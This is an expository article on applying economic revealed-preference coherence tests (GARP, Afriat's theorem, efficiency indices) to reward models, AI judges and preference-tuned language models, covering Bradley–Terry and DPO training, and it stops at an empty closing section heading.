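# Testing reward models and preference-tuned AI models for coherent preferences

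## Reward models, preference tuning and the idea of a coherence test

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. Developers of AI language models (programs that produce text one word or word fragment at a time) train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then use the scores to train the language model that the public uses. The reward model stands in for human preferences during that training because people cannot grade every response the language model produces.

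Revealed preference theory is a branch of economics that infers people's objectives from their choices. Economists first check whether pursuing any single objective could have produced those choices, and a coherence test is a check of this kind. Economists designed these tests for people, mostly shoppers, and researchers have recently run them on language models too.

### From comparisons to scores

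Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two short AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question whose answer nobody can look up. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that people can't put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text, but can say fairly reliably which of two paragraphs they like more. So developers collect comparisons. Each record holds a prompt, the response the labeller chose and the one they rejected. Some labellers also mark how much better the chosen response was, but developers usually discard that and keep only which response was preferred.

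To turn comparisons into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The probability that a labeller prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. If A scores one point more than B, then P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and a gap of three gives 95%. The logarithm of the odds that A wins equals A's score minus B's.

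Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number. In training, the model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and the developers adjust its weights to reduce the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss for a pair is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. A network that gives each prompt and response one number, without seeing the other response, is called a scalar reward model.

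Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Adding ten points to every score does not change any predicted probability, and neither does adding a different amount for each prompt. If a poem scores 4 and an answer about tax scores 2, the poem is therefore not necessarily better.

The formula also assumes much more than a ranking. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under the formula, each pair is one point apart, so A and C must be two points apart, and labellers must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real labellers may prefer A to C at a different rate. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems right.

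Some researchers drop the assumption and train a pairwise preference model, which reads the two responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) writes this probability as σ(U), where U is a quantity the model computes for each pair. If U always equals the first response's score minus the second's, the pairwise model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, it can represent patterns of preference that no list of scores can.

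### From scores to a tuned policy

The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. OpenAI established the standard training procedure in 2022 with InstructGPT. First, developers train the policy to imitate good answers. Next, they collect comparisons between its responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

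Developers do not let the policy chase the score without limit. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, so a policy that produces very different text can get high scores for bad responses. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only one high-scoring answer.

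This objective has an exact solution. The best policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, A and B, which the starting model produces 10% and 90% of the time. If the reward model scores A one point higher and β = 1, the odds of A rise from 1:9 to 2.7:9, and the tuned policy produces A 23% of the time. That figure rises to 45% with β = 0.5 and to above 99.9% with β = 0.1.

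In the first of those cases, the reward model ranks A above B, but the policy that is optimal for that reward produces B about three times in four. Anyone who inferred the reward from the policy's most frequent response would get the order backwards.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to reach the same solution without a separate reward model. They turned the solution around and wrote the reward in terms of the policy:

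r(response) = β × log(tuned probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another, so the last term cancels. Each comparison can then be predicted from the policy's own probabilities, and developers can fit the policy to the comparisons directly, with no scoring network and no reinforcement learning. In the example above, the tuned policy at β = 1 moved A from 10% to 23% and B from 90% to 77%. The logarithm of 23/10 minus the logarithm of 77/90 is 1, up to rounding, which equals the score gap. The subtitle of the DPO paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model" for this reason. DPO in this form keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, but the scores are now implicit in the policy. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant. The term "preference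 tuning" covers training both with and without a separate reward model.

### What there is to test

The reward model is the first candidate for a coherence test. A tester can compare its scores for given responses, or find the highest-scoring option in a set and treat it as the model's choice.

An AI judge is a language model that receives a prompt, two responses and an instruction to say which response is better. A widely used instruction is to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, without favouring the longer response or the one that comes first. Judges have spread because they are cheap. Lambert puts a single human comparison at a dollar or more in 2026, and a judge's verdict at less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model picks the response that better fits a written principle, and its verdicts become training data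 for a reward model, so any incoherence in the judge can pass into the reward. Rawat adds that the preferences in such data no longer trace back to a sample of people but to whatever did the labelling.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. If that is right, an AI judge could do well on a coherence test even though its judgments are consistently biased.

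The tuned policy is the third object. Testers can put a menu of options in the prompt and ask it to choose, or they can measure how often it produces one response instead of another. The stated choice is itself text that training has shaped, and it may not match those frequencies. A result for one of the three objects cannot be assumed to hold for the others. A judge may be erratic while the reward model trained on its verdicts gives stable scores, and a policy may mostly produce the response that its reward model ranks lower, as in the example with β = 1.

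### Whether there is an objective to find

When a shopper who could have either tea or coffee takes tea, economists say that the choice reveals a preference for tea. Paul Samuelson proposed the first formal condition on such choices in 1938. With enough choices, one can try to reconstruct what the shopper was maximising, provided that the choices are consistent with one another.

A few definitions make "fit together" exact. A preference relation specifies, for pairs of options, whether the first is at least as good as the second. A is strictly preferred to B when A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. The relation is complete if, in every pair, at least one option is at least as good as the other. If each is at least as good as the other, they are tied. The relation is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least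 as good as C. A utility function gives each option a number so that one option is at least as good as another exactly when its number is at least as high.

Violations of completeness are hard to detect in practice, because a judge that can answer only "A" or "B" will give a verdict on every pair, even if it has no stable preference between them. Tests are better at detecting violations of transitivity, such as a cycle in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

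Cycles do not require foolishness. Imagine a judge that compares two responses on accuracy, brevity and tone and picks whichever wins on two of the three. Here is how three responses rank on each:

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Suppose a judge compares responses on accuracy, tone and brevity, and prefers whichever wins on two of the three. A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. No utility function u can represent these preferences. The first two require u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(C), so u(A) > u(C), but the third requires u(C) > u(A). The same contradiction arises for any function that gives each response a single number. A scalar reward model is such a function, so its own ranking cannot contain this cycle.

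Conversely, a complete and transitive relation over a finite list of options always has a utility function. One such function scores each option by counting the options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as every option that B is at least as good as, so A's score cannot be lower than B's. If A is strictly better than B, A's score is higher, because A's count includes A and B's does not.

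So for a finite list, a utility function exists if and only if preferences are complete and transitive. Economists call this kind of result a representation theorem. Such a theorem shows that choices satisfy certain conditions if and only if some objective rationalises them, meaning that maximising it would produce every observed choice. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using these theorems to test AI models. The test needs only the model's own responses to a set of choice problems, without correct answers or human labels. For purchases under a budget, the condition is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which compares chains of choices with the prices at which they were made. Rawat points out that the Bradley–Terry model is more restrictive than GARP because it also fixes how the probabilities combine (the 73%, 73% and 88% above).

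If a model's choices satisfy the full set of conditions, no further test of the same choices can show them to be irrational in the theorem's sense. But many different utility functions usually fit the same finite set of choices, and Andrews says that the objective behind coherent choices could be terrible.

Developers train policies on the reward, and they also use it to pick the best of several candidate responses and to filter training data. In each case they take a higher score to mean that people would like the response more. This assumes that the comparisons behind the score contain a single ordering for the reward model to learn, but they may not. Lambert notes that measured preferences may stop being transitive as the setting in which people give them grows more complex, that labellers' preferences can shift as they work through many examples, and that the way choices appear on a screen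 affects what people pick. Different labellers may also want different things.

The way developers collect comparisons can also hide the problem. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, giving six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, so this method misses any cycles that would have appeared if a labeller had judged the pairs one at a time.

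A scalar reward model returns scores that form a consistent ordering whether or not the preferences it learned from had one, so testing for coherence requires examining the choices themselves. So far, researchers have done this much more for AI judges and language models than for reward models. There are gaps even for policies. In March 2026, Rawat knew of no study that had run GARP tests on policies tuned with the newer methods that relax the Bradley–Terry assumption.

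## How the budget test works: GARP and Afriat's theorem

The generalized axiom applies to purchases in which a chooser with a fixed budget decides how much of each good to buy at given prices. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. In each of 25 rounds, they gave the model 100 points to divide between two goods at randomly drawn prices, and they then checked whether one objective could explain all 25 answers.

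On occasion t, p_t is the list of prices and x_t is the chosen bundle, which lists a quantity of each good. The bundle's cost is p_t·x_t, the sum of each quantity times its price. At prices (1, 2), for example, the bundle (2, 4) costs 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. The budget set on occasion t contains every bundle that costs no more than x_t at prices p_t.

### What a purchase reveals

Suppose a chooser has 10 to spend on each of two occasions and makes these choices:

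| Prices | Choice | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 8 | 10 |

At prices (1, 2), the chooser pays 10 for the bundle (2, 4) when (4, 2) would have cost 8, and so treats (2, 4) as better. At prices (2, 1), the chooser does the reverse, paying 10 for (4, 2) when (2, 4) would have cost 8.

Economists describe the clash with three relations:

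- x_t is *directly revealed preferred* to x_s if x_s cost no more than x_t on occasion t, that is, p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t.
- The direct preference is *strict* if x_s cost less, that is, p_t·x_s < p_t·x_t.
- x_t is *revealed preferred* to x_s if a chain of direct comparisons, of any length, leads from x_t to x_s.

A set of choices satisfies GARP if, whenever x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, x_s is not strictly directly revealed preferred to x_t, which means that p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s. The two choices in the table violate GARP with a chain of one link.

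Longer chains matter once there are three goods. Suppose a chooser buys one unit of a single good each time. It buys the first good at prices (2, 1, 3), the second at (3, 2, 1), and the third at (1, 3, 2), always paying 2. When it bought the first good, the second cost only 1. When it bought the second, the third cost only 1, and when it bought the third, the first cost only 1. The remaining good always cost 3, more than the chooser spent. No two of these purchases contradict each other, but together they form a cycle in which the first good is preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

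Samuelson's 1938 condition, now called the weak axiom (WARP), covers only contradictions between pairs of choices, so the three purchases pass it. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains with the strong axiom (SARP), which rules out every cycle among different bundles, even if the buyer could like them all equally. Suppose both goods cost 1 and someone buys (4, 6) one day and (6, 4) the next. These choices violate SARP but not GARP, because GARP allows such ties. Sydney Afriat used a condition equivalent to GARP in 1967 under the name cyclical consistency, and Hal Varian gave it its present form and name in 1982.

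With only two goods, any violation of GARP includes two choices that contradict each other, so a tester only needs to check pairs. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states WARP in a form that allows ties, and this form is equivalent to GARP for two goods.

### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that anyone who maximises a sensible utility function satisfies GARP. Afriat's contribution was the converse. For any finite set of purchases, these four statements are equivalent:

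1. Some locally non-satiated preference relation rationalises the choices. "Locally non-satiated" means that, however close one looks to any bundle, there is another that the chooser likes strictly better.
2. The choices satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t, one of each per occasion, such that u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of occasions s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the choices.

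The inequalities in the third statement are the Afriat inequalities. One can read u_t as the utility of the bundle chosen on occasion t, and λ_t as the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought on that occasion. The right-hand side converts the difference in cost between the two bundles, at occasion t's prices, into utility. If x_s would have cost 2 less than x_t, its utility must be lower by at least 2λ_t.

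In the two-budget example, the inequalities are

u_2 − u_1 ≤ −2λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −2λ_2.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

If the chooser instead takes (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1), each chosen bundle again costs 10, but the other would now have cost 11. Neither choice reveals a preference between the two bundles, so the pair passes GARP. The inequalities become u_2 − u_1 ≤ λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ λ_2, and setting u_1 = u_2 = 0 and λ_1 = λ_2 = 1 satisfies them.

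Numbers that satisfy the inequalities also supply a utility function. For each occasion, take the expression u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t), and let U(x) be the smallest of these values. For a bundle with a units of the first good and b of the second, the passing example gives

U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 10.

At prices (1, 2), every affordable bundle has a + 2b ≤ 10, so its utility is at most 0. The bundle (4, 3) has utility 0, so no affordable bundle is better. The same argument works for (3, 4) at the other prices.

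If both λs stay at 1, any value of u_2 − u_1 from −1 to 1 fits equally well. The two choices therefore don't show whether the chooser prefers (4, 3), prefers (3, 4) or likes them equally.

The hard step in the proof is constructing the numbers u and λ from GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues start with the bundles that no other bundle ranks above, then work down the revealed ranking. At each level, they set u low enough and λ high enough to satisfy every inequality involving bundles on higher levels. GARP ensures that the inequalities between bundles on the same level also hold.

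### Which assumptions matter

On ordinary budgets, the fourth statement rules out no more purchase data than the first, even though it adds that more of any good is always better and that utility is concave. (A concave utility function never ranks a mixture of two bundles below the worse of the two.) For example, a chooser whose utility is a² + b² dislikes mixtures and, when prices differ, spends everything on the cheaper good. Someone whose utility is a + b, which is concave, does the same. Similarly, a person who dislikes the second good never buys it, and neither does a person who likes it too little to pay for it. Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, credit Varian with the general point that no finite set of purchases can refute continuity or concavity.

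This depends on the budget set having a straight edge. Suppose a tester instead offers pairs of bundles, and the chooser takes (8, 1) over (5, 5) and also (1, 8) over (5, 5). The midpoint of (8, 1) and (1, 8) is (4.5, 4.5), which contains less of both goods than (5, 5). No increasing, concave utility function can explain both choices, although a² + b² can.

The non-satiation assumption is necessary because a chooser who is indifferent between all bundles could pick anything, so a constant utility function would rationalise any data. Local non-satiation rules this out by requiring that every bundle has a strictly better one nearby. If x_s was strictly cheaper than x_t on occasion t, the chooser could have afforded a bundle near x_s that was slightly better than x_s. The chooser still took x_t, so x_t must be strictly better than x_s.

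The argument works only if goods can be bought in arbitrarily small amounts. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which goods come only in whole units. A consumer with a budget of 3 buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). These choices violate GARP because each time the other good would have cost 1 less. Yet the consumer may be maximising the total number of units, since the budget buys only one unit at either set of prices and the leftover 1 is worth nothing to them. If they could spend the leftover money on something divisible, maximising would again imply GARP.

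A tester who replaces the budget line with a short list of options therefore can't always treat a GARP violation as proof of incoherence. Marcel Richter's 1966 congruence axiom doesn't use prices and works for options of any kind. It treats a chosen option as revealed preferred to everything else on the menu, and as strictly preferred to any option the chooser would not accept from that menu. Like GARP, it rules out cycles that contain a strict preference. To apply it, the tester must know every option the chooser would accept from a menu, and a single answer does not show that.

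### Running the test

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) sets out the two standard ways to check a set of T purchases.

The first treats each purchase as a point in a graph. The program calculates what every chosen bundle would have cost on every occasion and draws an arrow from t to s whenever x_s was affordable on occasion t. Warshall's algorithm then adds a direct arrow from the start of every chain of arrows to its end. It takes each point k in turn and, wherever arrows run from i to k and from k to j, adds one from i to j. Finally, the program looks for violations, which are pairs where an arrow runs from t to s and x_t was strictly cheaper than x_s on occasion s. The number of steps grows with T³, so 25 purchases take about 15,600 steps, which is trivial for a computer.

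The other way is to solve the Afriat inequalities with a linear programming solver. There are about T² inequalities in 2T unknowns. Linear programs cannot include the strict requirement λ_t > 0, but multiplying all the us and λs by the same positive number leaves the inequalities true, so one can require λ_t ≥ 1 instead. If the solver finds a solution, the tester also gets a utility function, which the graph method does not provide. The graph method does, however, identify which purchases conflict.

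### Measuring how badly choices fail

GARP is a yes-or-no condition, and people usually fail it when they make many choices. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) applied it to an earlier experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three goods 50 times, and only 20 of them passed. Economists therefore use indices that distinguish small violations from large ones.

The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in the early 1970s. For a fraction f between 0 and 1, x_t counts as directly revealed preferred to x_s only if x_s would have cost no more than f times what the chooser paid for x_t. Lowering f removes comparisons, which makes GARP easier to satisfy. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of f at which the choices pass. In the failing example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10. Both comparisons remain and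 contradict each other when f is above 0.8, and both disappear when f is below 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8. In general, a program finds the CCEI by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it and checking GARP each time.

The money pump index measures how much money a trader could extract from the chooser, as a share of the chooser's spending. In the example, the trader buys (2, 4) for 8 at prices (2, 1) and sells it to the chooser for 10 at prices (1, 2). The trader also buys (4, 2) for 8 at prices (1, 2) and sells it to the chooser for 10 at prices (2, 1). The profit is 4 and the chooser spends 20, so the index is 4/20 = 0.2. Zero is the best score. If the data contain several cycles, each has its own index, and the tester has to report an average or an extreme.

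The Houtman–Maks index counts choices instead of money. It is the largest number of choices that together satisfy GARP, often given as a share of the total. In the example, dropping either choice removes the violation, so the score is one out of two. The index doesn't measure the size of a violation, and finding the largest consistent subset can take a long time when there are many choices.

The CCEI has a technical flaw, which is that it can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the chooser takes (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), paying 10, and takes (4, 3) at prices (2, 1), paying 11. At the first prices, (4, 3) would also have cost 10, so (2, 4) must be at least as good. At the second prices, (2, 4) would have cost only 8, so (4, 3) must be strictly better. These two comparisons violate GARP, but any f below 1 removes the first one because it rests on an exact tie. The CCEI is therefore 1, while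 the money pump index is 3/21, or about 0.14.

A tester can avoid this problem by drawing the prices for each occasion independently from a continuous distribution. Andrews proves that exact ties then have probability zero, provided the chooser spends the whole budget and responds only to the current occasion's prices and income. A language model may not meet the last condition if it sees its earlier answers in the same conversation. The money pump index doesn't require this precaution, but Andrews points out that a small change in a bundle can make it jump. If the second bundle above were (4, 3.01) instead of (4, 3), it would have cost slightly more than 10 on the first occasion, the cycle would disappear, and the index would drop from 0.14 to 0.

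The meaning of a CCEI of 0.8 is more contentious. Many empirical papers say that such a consumer wastes 20% of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal the consumer could have reached for less, and that no utility function fits the choices to supply that goal. Even if the goal is just to buy the same bundles, the waste need not be 20%. In Echenique's example, the CCEI is 0.8 and the consumer makes two purchases that cost 1 each. Buying each bundle at the other occasion's prices would have cost 1.3 in total instead of 2, a saving of 35%.

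Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a narrower reading. If a consumer's CCEI is 0.8, then under some well-behaved utility function, the consumer could never have saved appreciably more than 20% while reaching the same utility. Under every well-behaved utility function, the consumer could have saved about 20% in this way at least once. Echenique also recommends this wording, so the disagreement is mostly about how loosely others have used the index.

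Comparing two choosers is harder to defend. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. For the prices in Echenique's example, the indices come out as follows, with the example above for comparison:

| Chooser | CCEI | Money pump index, worst cycle | Houtman–Maks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-budget example | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 of 2 |
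| Alice | 0.8 | 0.3 | 9 of 10 |
| Bob | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 of 10 |

Only the Houtman–Maks index shows that Alice is far more consistent than Bob. The CCEI depends on the most serious violation, so one bad choice in ten can lower it as much as five. Echenique also constructs a case in which the CCEI rises from about 0.42 to 0.5 even though the two sets of tastes move further apart. That case relies on a measure of the distance between tastes that Echenique admits is arbitrary. The Alice and Bob example doesn't need such a measure, so it is the more convincing objection.

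Scores also depend on the budgets. In another of Echenique's examples, a chooser switches from one fixed set of tastes to another between two purchases. The CCEI is about 0.2 for one pair of budgets, but a second pair, which assigns the same three price levels to different goods, produces no violation. The CCEI has no natural pass mark. Varian once proposed 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", because the number was familiar from statistical significance.

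Nitsch et al. (2022) found, in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total, that the CCEI has low reliability, meaning that a person's score in one round is a poor predictor of their score in the next. Aguiar and Kashaev cite this as evidence that the CCEI is highly sensitive to measurement design, but low reliability is the more exact description. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, another experiment on people, the correlation between two rounds was −0.03 for the CCEI and 0.02 for the money pump index. It was higher for Houtman–Maks (0.30) and for the minimum cost index (0.35), which measures the lowest cost of removing enough comparisons to break every cycle, probably because a single extreme choice has less influence on these two indices.

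These results come from people, and a language model might be more or less stable. A single CCEI from 25 answers deserves little weight, but a tester can repeat the exercise with a model, as Chen and colleagues did 100 times for each kind of good.

### Whether random choices would pass

A pass is informative only if an incoherent chooser would probably have failed. In 1962 Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random from their budget lines, and in 1987 Stephen Bronars turned the idea into the standard check, according to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022). The tester simulates many choosers who pick uniformly at random from each budget line. The share of them that violate GARP is the test's power against random choice.

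In the two-budget example, we can calculate by hand how often random choices pass. A bundle on the budget line at prices (1, 2) is also affordable at prices (2, 1) only if it contains at most 3⅓ units of the first good, which is true of a third of the line. The same holds for the second good on the other line. A violation requires both choices to fall in these thirds, so a random chooser violates GARP one time in nine and passes 89% of the time. The pass by (4, 3) and (3, 4) is therefore very weak evidence of an objective.

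More choices make the test much harder to pass by chance. If the chooser made five purchases at each of the two price pairs, a violation would need just one purchase in the relevant third of each line. A random chooser would then pass about 25% of the time. With ten purchases at each price pair, it would pass about 3% of the time.

The rate at which simulated choosers pass GARP varies widely across real designs. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019), it ranged from 23% to 68%. The researchers generated some of the choosers uniformly at random and built the others by drawing from choices that real participants had made on each budget. The second method often gives a fairer comparison, since real people rarely choose uniformly. A tester can also compare CCEI scores. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, 25,000 simulated random choosers had an average CCEI of 0.60.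 A score of 0.95 on those budgets would be well above what random choice usually produces, but with only two or three budgets it might not be.

Adding goods to a GARP test without adding budgets makes it easier for random choices to pass, while adding budgets makes it harder. This qualifies Andrews's suggestion that GARP may be more demanding in richer settings than the two-good ones that researchers have given to language models. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, draw two crossing budgets for two goods, on which random choices pass 40/49 of the time, or 82%. With a third good, the figure rises to about 95%. They prove that, for a fixed number of choices and under mild conditions on prices, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as goods are added.

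Random choices among many goods rarely form a cycle because every cycle needs at least one unlikely link. Somewhere in the cycle, a bundle chosen on one occasion must also have been affordable on another occasion when prices were higher on average, relative to the budget. That can happen only if the bundle is weighted heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap on that other occasion. A random chooser usually spreads spending thinly across all the goods, much as a long run of coin flips usually gives about half heads, so the spending is rarely lopsided enough to form the link.

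Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with price variation matched to grocery purchases in Denver. With ten choices, random behaviour passed more than 90% of the time once there were nine goods. With 50 choices, the pass rate still reached 95% by 20 goods. Budgets with more similar prices cross more often and give a stronger test. With 25 choices, random behaviour passed 90% of the time at 14 goods, and halving the spread of prices raised that number to 42.

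Using only two goods therefore doesn't make a test worse at detecting random choice, although it does remove the longer cycles. Tests are weaker at this when they have few budgets, budgets that rarely cross, or many goods. But a chooser can be incoherent without choosing randomly. Someone might handle two goods without trouble and lose track of ten, and a two-good test would miss that failure. Experimenters have added goods partly to make the task more demanding.

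The Bronars check also doesn't cover choosers who follow a mechanical rule. Someone who always spends half the budget on each good passes GARP at any prices, because those purchases maximise a × b. Someone who spends everything on whichever good the tester lists first also passes if the order never changes, but can violate GARP if the tester shuffles the order between occasions.

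## Which failures each kind of model can show

Some learned models are certain to pass GARP, like the chooser who always spends half the budget on each good. The form of their output makes violations impossible, so running the test on them is a waste of effort.

### Scalar reward models

For a fixed prompt, a reward model gives each response y a score r(y). A tester offers the model menus of responses and treats the highest-scoring option on each menu as the model's choice. We assume that every menu has exactly one highest-scoring option and that the tester always finds it.

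If the model chooses x when a different option y is on the menu, then r(x) > r(y). Along a chain of such choices, from x to y to z and so on, the score falls at every step. A chain that came back to x would imply r(x) > r(x), which is impossible. The choices therefore contain no cycle among different options, so they satisfy SARP.

Choices that satisfy SARP also satisfy GARP. A GARP violation requires a chain from x_t to x_s and an occasion s on which x_t was strictly cheaper than x_s. The two bundles must differ, because no bundle is cheaper than itself. The violation would therefore be a cycle among different bundles, which SARP excludes.

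This proof holds no matter how the model got its scores. A network with random weights is perfectly transitive, and so is a rule that ranks responses alphabetically. A scalar reward model is transitive because it gives each response a single score, so its transitivity is no evidence that the preferences it learned from were coherent.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. To match those rates under the Bradley–Terry model, each winner would have to score log 2, or about 0.69, above the loser, so the three gaps would add up to about 2.08. But for any scalar reward,

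(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

A reward model trained on these labels still outputs three scores, so its ranking contains no cycles, just as if the labels had been consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, a scalar reward can agree with the majority of labellers on every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle.

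### How a scalar model's choices can still clash

The proof assumed no ties. If A, B and C have equal scores, something other than the score has to determine the choice. A program that takes whichever option comes first on the menu can then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. The shopper who could buy only whole units violated GARP because one unit of either good gave the same utility.

Ties arise when a network's internal representation does not distinguish two responses, because the final layer then gives both the same number. They also arise when the scale is coarse. In *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated the helpfulness of one response at a time with a single digit. Even when ten ratings were averaged for each response, 27% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied for one model and 36% for the other.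 A reward model that outputs a decimal number should tie much less often.

Inexact search can also produce a clash, if it misses the best option on one menu and finds it on another.

A third source is wording. The model scores text, so a paraphrase of A is a new input with its own score. If the tester records both versions as "A", the choices can contradict each other even though the scores do not. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, used a language model to paraphrase prompts and responses, then checked whether reward models still scored the better response higher. A reward model they trained in the usual way lost 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the type of task. A loss of 5 points means the ranking reversed on at least 5% of pairs, and probably more, since some reversals correct a wrong ranking. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would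 make part of the loss legitimate.

Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the loss from 5.0 points to 1.4 on ordinary chat, but the loss rose slightly on reasoning tasks, from 4.9 to 5.5. Rewording the prompt alone seems to matter less. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested seven reward models and found that differences between three paraphrases of the prompt accounted for only 1% to 5% of the total variance in scores. But that total includes large differences between unrelated prompts, so rewording a prompt could still reverse the order of two responses with close scores.

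The tester must also use the same network throughout. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with the same settings, the new models disagreed with the originals on 15% to 19% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each model's ranking has no cycles, but a record that mixes choices from several models may contain a cycle.

If a budget test states the prices in the prompt, every purchase comes with a different prompt, and the model may rank the same bundles differently each time. The proof doesn't apply across those rankings, so a tester who wants its guarantee has to keep one prompt and change only which bundles are on the menu.

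### Why scores from different prompts are not comparable

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and add to it any number c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt:

(r(x, chosen) + c(x)) − (r(x, rejected) + c(x)) = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected).

The constant c(x) cancels, so the comparisons fit equally well whatever its value. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by some c(x), and show that equivalent rewards also lead to the same optimal policy. Adding c(x) multiplies every e^(reward/β) for a given prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

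An ordering of responses across prompts will never contain a cycle, but the Bradley–Terry loss gives no reason to read it as a preference.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the formula does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. The constants are free because developers collect comparisons only between answers to the same prompt. If labellers also compared answers to different prompts, those comparisons would link the constants.

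Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores on a set of 519 prompts, although human ratings showed essentially no variation from prompt to prompt. The free constant can't be the whole explanation, because three of the models were trained on numerical ratings, which penalises a wrong constant. Differences between prompts still made up 34%, 51% and 57% of the variance in those models' scores, not much less than the 45%, 53% and 64% for the three models trained on comparisons.

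The constants can still carry useful information for comparing responses across prompts, although the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee it. On another dataset, where human ratings did vary by prompt, the researchers kept the top-scoring 30% of responses across 378 prompts. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt, and selected the top 30% again. The subtraction didn't change how responses to the same prompt ranked, but the average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

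### Pairwise preference models and AI judges

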